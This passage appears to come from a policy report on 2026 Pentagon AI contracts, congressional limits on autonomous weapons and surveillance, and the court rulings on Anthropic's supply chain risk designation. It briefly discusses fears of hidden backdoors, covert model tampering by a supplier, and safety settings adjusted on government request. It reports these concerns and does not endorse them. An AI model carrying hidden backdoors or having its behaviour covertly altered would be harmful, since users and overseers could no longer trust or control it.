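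OpenAI's weapons clause applies where law or policy "requires human control", but the directive requires human judgment, which may not be needed after someone decides to deploy the weapon. A weapon could therefore comply with the directive and still select its own targets, and the Pentagon could argue that the clause does not apply to it. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would cover the same weapon if no person took part in the decision to strike.

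The directive may also change. On 5 June President Trump ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September, and to review it every year. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen its limits. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* finds this argument dubious on the public evidence. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI. The sentence about testing weapons cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. If a new directive required less human involvement, the Pentagon could argue that the clause did too.

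The law therefore forbids a good deal, but it is weakest on the two uses that Anthropic singled out, surveillance and weapons. OpenAI's March addition closes much of the gap on surveillance, but its published terms do not do the same for weapons, where OpenAI relies on its technical safeguards.

### What the other suppliers accepted

Google followed in late April with looser terms. It amended its existing contract to allow "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reported that the contract gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, added that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings when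 the government asks. OpenAI says it kept control of its own safety settings.

Google says it shares the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". More than 600 employees had signed a letter urging the company not to make the deal. In 2018 a staff revolt led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, but this time management told employees that it "proudly" works with the military, Fortune (2026) reported. Google had shown some selectivity in February, when, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

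The Pentagon later named eight companies that had agreed to supply its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. Meta is not on the list, although contractors had been building its Llama models into government systems since 2024. The announcement does not give each company's terms, and "lawful operational use" could describe either OpenAI's contract or Google's looser one.

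The released contracts do not resolve this. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents for Google or xAI, but in September it was still waiting for those companies' equivalents of OpenAI's classified agreement. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August. Anthropic had hoped to join the same portal.

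One company's refusal protects very little when the Pentagon has this many suppliers. If Anthropic's terms forbid a job, the Pentagon can take it to a company with looser terms, and each company has a commercial reason not to be the strictest.

### Limits written by Congress

A statute would avoid that problem because it would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. It would also answer the objection that technology executives should not make rules for the military. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, urged Congress to legislate through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

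The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a detailed version in June. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would write the directive's human judgment standard and review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Two Democratic senators supplied most of the text, and Republicans accepted it into the committee's bill. The text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

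Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That would seem to rule out the profiles in the location-data example. But Liang notes that the committee's protections are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. One of these, the AI Guardrails Act, would require an individual legal basis for domestic monitoring with AI, according to a summary on Congress.wiki, though it allows time-limited waivers.

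The weapons provisions leave a larger gap. The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal duty, but a person could still meet it by exercising judgment when deploying a weapon that then picks its own targets. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the draft also does not directly address the existing waiver. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) called putting the directive into law necessary but insufficient, and warned that without ways to hold people accountable it might preserve only "the appearance of human control". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" to give operators at least a few seconds to think before approving a strike, though that is still very little time to check a target.

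Statutes change slowly, which is a problem when models improve every few months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, forcing Congress to reconsider them. That seems better than leaving the limits to private contracts, most of which the public cannot read.

The House bill gives the Pentagon more freedom. It would require an updated weapons policy within a year, with procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force, but it leaves most of the detail to the department. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. A Senate vote to take up the bill failed in July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense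 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). If the Senate's limits become law, they will apply under every "all lawful uses" clause the Pentagon has signed, including those with suppliers that never asked for such limits.

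## The courts divide over Anthropic's designation, March to December 2026

Hegseth's letters of 3 March excluded Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the Pentagon in two courts. Congress drafted the first law, Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252), in 2010 because it feared attacks on military systems through their suppliers. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act). Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under the 2018 Act, so Anthropic challenged that designation there. On 9 March it challenged the Section 3252 designation and the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted on 27 February in the federal District Court in San Francisco.

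The two definitions of a supply chain risk overlap, but Congress wrote the later one more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes passages from the D.C. Circuit's opinion that show this.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | a similar list that includes "manipulate" |
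| Main safeguard | a written finding that milder measures will not do, explained to Congress | notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Result for Anthropic | District Court set the designation aside, 27 August | D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2-1, 25 September |

An American supplier is plainly "any person", but it is much harder to call one an adversary. "Manipulate" is more ambiguous, since it can mean to tamper deceitfully or to control how something works.

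### The Michael memorandum

The Pentagon relied mainly on a four-page memorandum for both designations. Emil Michael, its chief negotiator with Anthropic, completed the memorandum on 2 March. Michael wrote that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" through its contract terms, and that this met the definition in Section 3252. He also wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. He added that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

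Michael then explained how a "potentially manageable" business negotiation had become a security threat. Anthropic had insisted on limits beyond those in the law and, by his account, had asked for a role in approving operations. It had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. These complaints concern Anthropic's conduct, not its technology, and two are about things its people said. They became Anthropic's best evidence that the Pentagon was punishing it for speech.

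The way the Pentagon produced the memorandum also hurt its case. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who runs research and engineering, said his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after a reorganisation, but the Pentagon did not show that it had changed the regulations. Michael wrote the assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Anthropic first saw his reasons on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

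### Whether Anthropic can alter a model in use

Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company has no access to installed models. An installed model is also fixed, so its behavior cannot drift over time. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers independently test each replacement model with prompts that imitate its intended uses, and compare its answers with those of other models and people. The Pentagon decides when to install it.

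The government gradually gave up its original claim. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would secretly build its moral and policy judgments into a future version. The court noted that the government had not shown why its own testing would miss such a change and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

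The D.C. Circuit gave the risk from updates much more weight. Its majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote kill switch, but said that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao had raised this concern at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

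The majority is right that an old, thoroughly tested model is of little use to a military that wants the latest one within 30 days of release. Testers can also miss behaviour they never think to look for. But these are reasons to worry about every AI supplier. OpenAI runs the safety software around its Pentagon models and can update it, so it could probably interfere faster than Anthropic. The Pentagon had particular reason to worry about Anthropic only if the company's open refusal of a contract term made secret tampering more likely, and the government produced no evidence that it did.

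### The San Francisco ruling

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and both posted orders. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Lin first held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had complained that Anthropic "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon. Lin also noted that officials had praised Claude during two years under Anthropic's limits, and that nobody in the record had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

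The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had kept quiet. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" clause was reason enough. But they had also written that the Pentagon, regardless of its contractual rights, feared hidden changes to Claude. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have prevented the action.

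Lin held that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before damaging the company's reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military" companies. Before acting, officials must normally disclose their unclassified evidence and accept a written reply, unless they can show a particular need for speed. Notice could have made a difference because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access.

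Lin also found that Hegseth had violated Section 3252. She read the law as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", which do not include openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also told Congress that no milder measure would work but had not discussed any. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to bar every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic.

The Pentagon may still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Lin thought these ordinary powers were enough to keep Claude out of military systems, but her reasoning is weaker where Anthropic is a subcontractor. She cited a regulation that stops contractors from giving debarred companies subcontracts worth more than $45,000, but it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a contractor could argue that ordinary Claude is one. The Pentagon could perhaps have closed this gap by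 banning Claude in its contracts, but its officials left no record of considering any milder option.

### The government's dealings over Mythos

Lin also pointed out that the government had kept working with Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports from around that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying it.

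The National Security Agency belongs to the Pentagon, so by these reports one part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model while another was removing Claude. A hostile supplier that helped to secure critical software could do serious damage, even if, as the government could argue, a tool for finding software flaws is less dangerous than one inside a command system. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would take that risk.

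### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The appeals judges had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the 2018 Act designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk quotes their view that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas suspending the designation would have meant judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

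On 25 September Katsas, joined by Rao, ruled for the Pentagon. Katsas read the 2018 Act to mean that a supplier can "manipulate" a product by shaping it so that it will not do certain things. He was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also ruled that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

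Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the other terms in the list, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it requires deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

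Katsas has a point about the consequences, since a soldier whose software refuses a lawful order is no safer if the supplier acted on principle. Congress also had the narrower 2010 definition available when it chose the words "any person" in 2018, which suggests that it wanted to cover more than enemies. But it could have done so and still required deceit, since a supplier with no foreign allegiance can tamper with a product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to different threats. Henderson's reading also fits how developers work. They all train their models to refuse some requests, so Katsas's reading would let the Pentagon treat almost any of them as a supply chain risk.

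Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation of Section 3252, so the two courts' statutory rulings can both be right. They conflict more directly over the Constitution. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's free-speech reasoning. He agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract in 2025. Officials also kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January 2026 and acted only after his final refusal.

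The timing cannot settle this disagreement, because Amodei made that refusal in a public statement, so the contract dispute and the criticism peaked on the same day. Katsas dismissed Hegseth's insults as rhetoric around a complaint about the contract, which is a fair reading of much of the post. Michael's memorandum is harder to dismiss that way, because he formally listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin also had to account for Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on ordinary commerce, and a disagreement over military contract terms explains neither well.

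The courts also disagreed about whether the lack of notice mattered. Katsas held that any mistake was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected it on 3 June. But Hegseth had called his decision "final" in February, so his refusal to reverse it in June is weak evidence that he would have decided the same way had he heard from Anthropic first.

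### The outside arguments

Anthropic attracted far more outside support than the Pentagon did. When Anthropic filed its main brief in the D.C. Circuit, no outside party had filed a brief supporting the government. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) were among those that filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's April order (2026) also listed former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

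Industry Trade Associations (2026) supported Anthropic too, although their members sell to the Pentagon. In San Francisco, associations of government contractors described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. These companies have a commercial interest in making designations harder to impose, but they showed that the designation harmed businesses that had taken no position on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Lin noted that more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had told it they were worried about the government's actions. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

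Support crossed political lines. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, criticised officials for attacking businesses on social media and making flimsy security allegations against them.

The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, sided with the Pentagon. *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026) agreed with Hegseth that no company should dictate the terms of war. After Lin's ruling, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) agreed with her that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But Thayer thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses.

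That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which both courts allow, but it justifies a designation only if the Pentagon cannot otherwise keep Claude out of its systems. Thayer's argument is most persuasive for products in which a contractor has embedded Claude, because the military could then depend on Anthropic's restrictions without having chosen to.

### The legal position at the end of 2026

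Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility or bad motive, and that an American company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who urged the court to take the case.

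The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The 2018 Act designation stands unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

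In the San Francisco case, the government appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction in April. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Any appeal against Lin's August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit, so the two appeals courts could disagree about whether the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic. That would make the Supreme Court more likely to take up the dispute.

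The Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products passed at the start of September. In early March, its chief information officer had ordered every part of the department to remove them within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. Lin held that order unlawful because it relied on Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. But the 2018 Act designation remained in force throughout and still gives the Pentagon a legal basis for excluding Claude.

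Contractors must therefore keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, but they can use it elsewhere. Amodei (2026) had read the designation this way on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, and Lin's ruling removed Hegseth's much broader ban on doing business with Anthropic. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, cannot use Claude in software it supplies for a military command system, but its engineers can use it on a project for an airline. Products for both markets that already contain code written with Claude's help are a harder case, and the trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on what to do with them.
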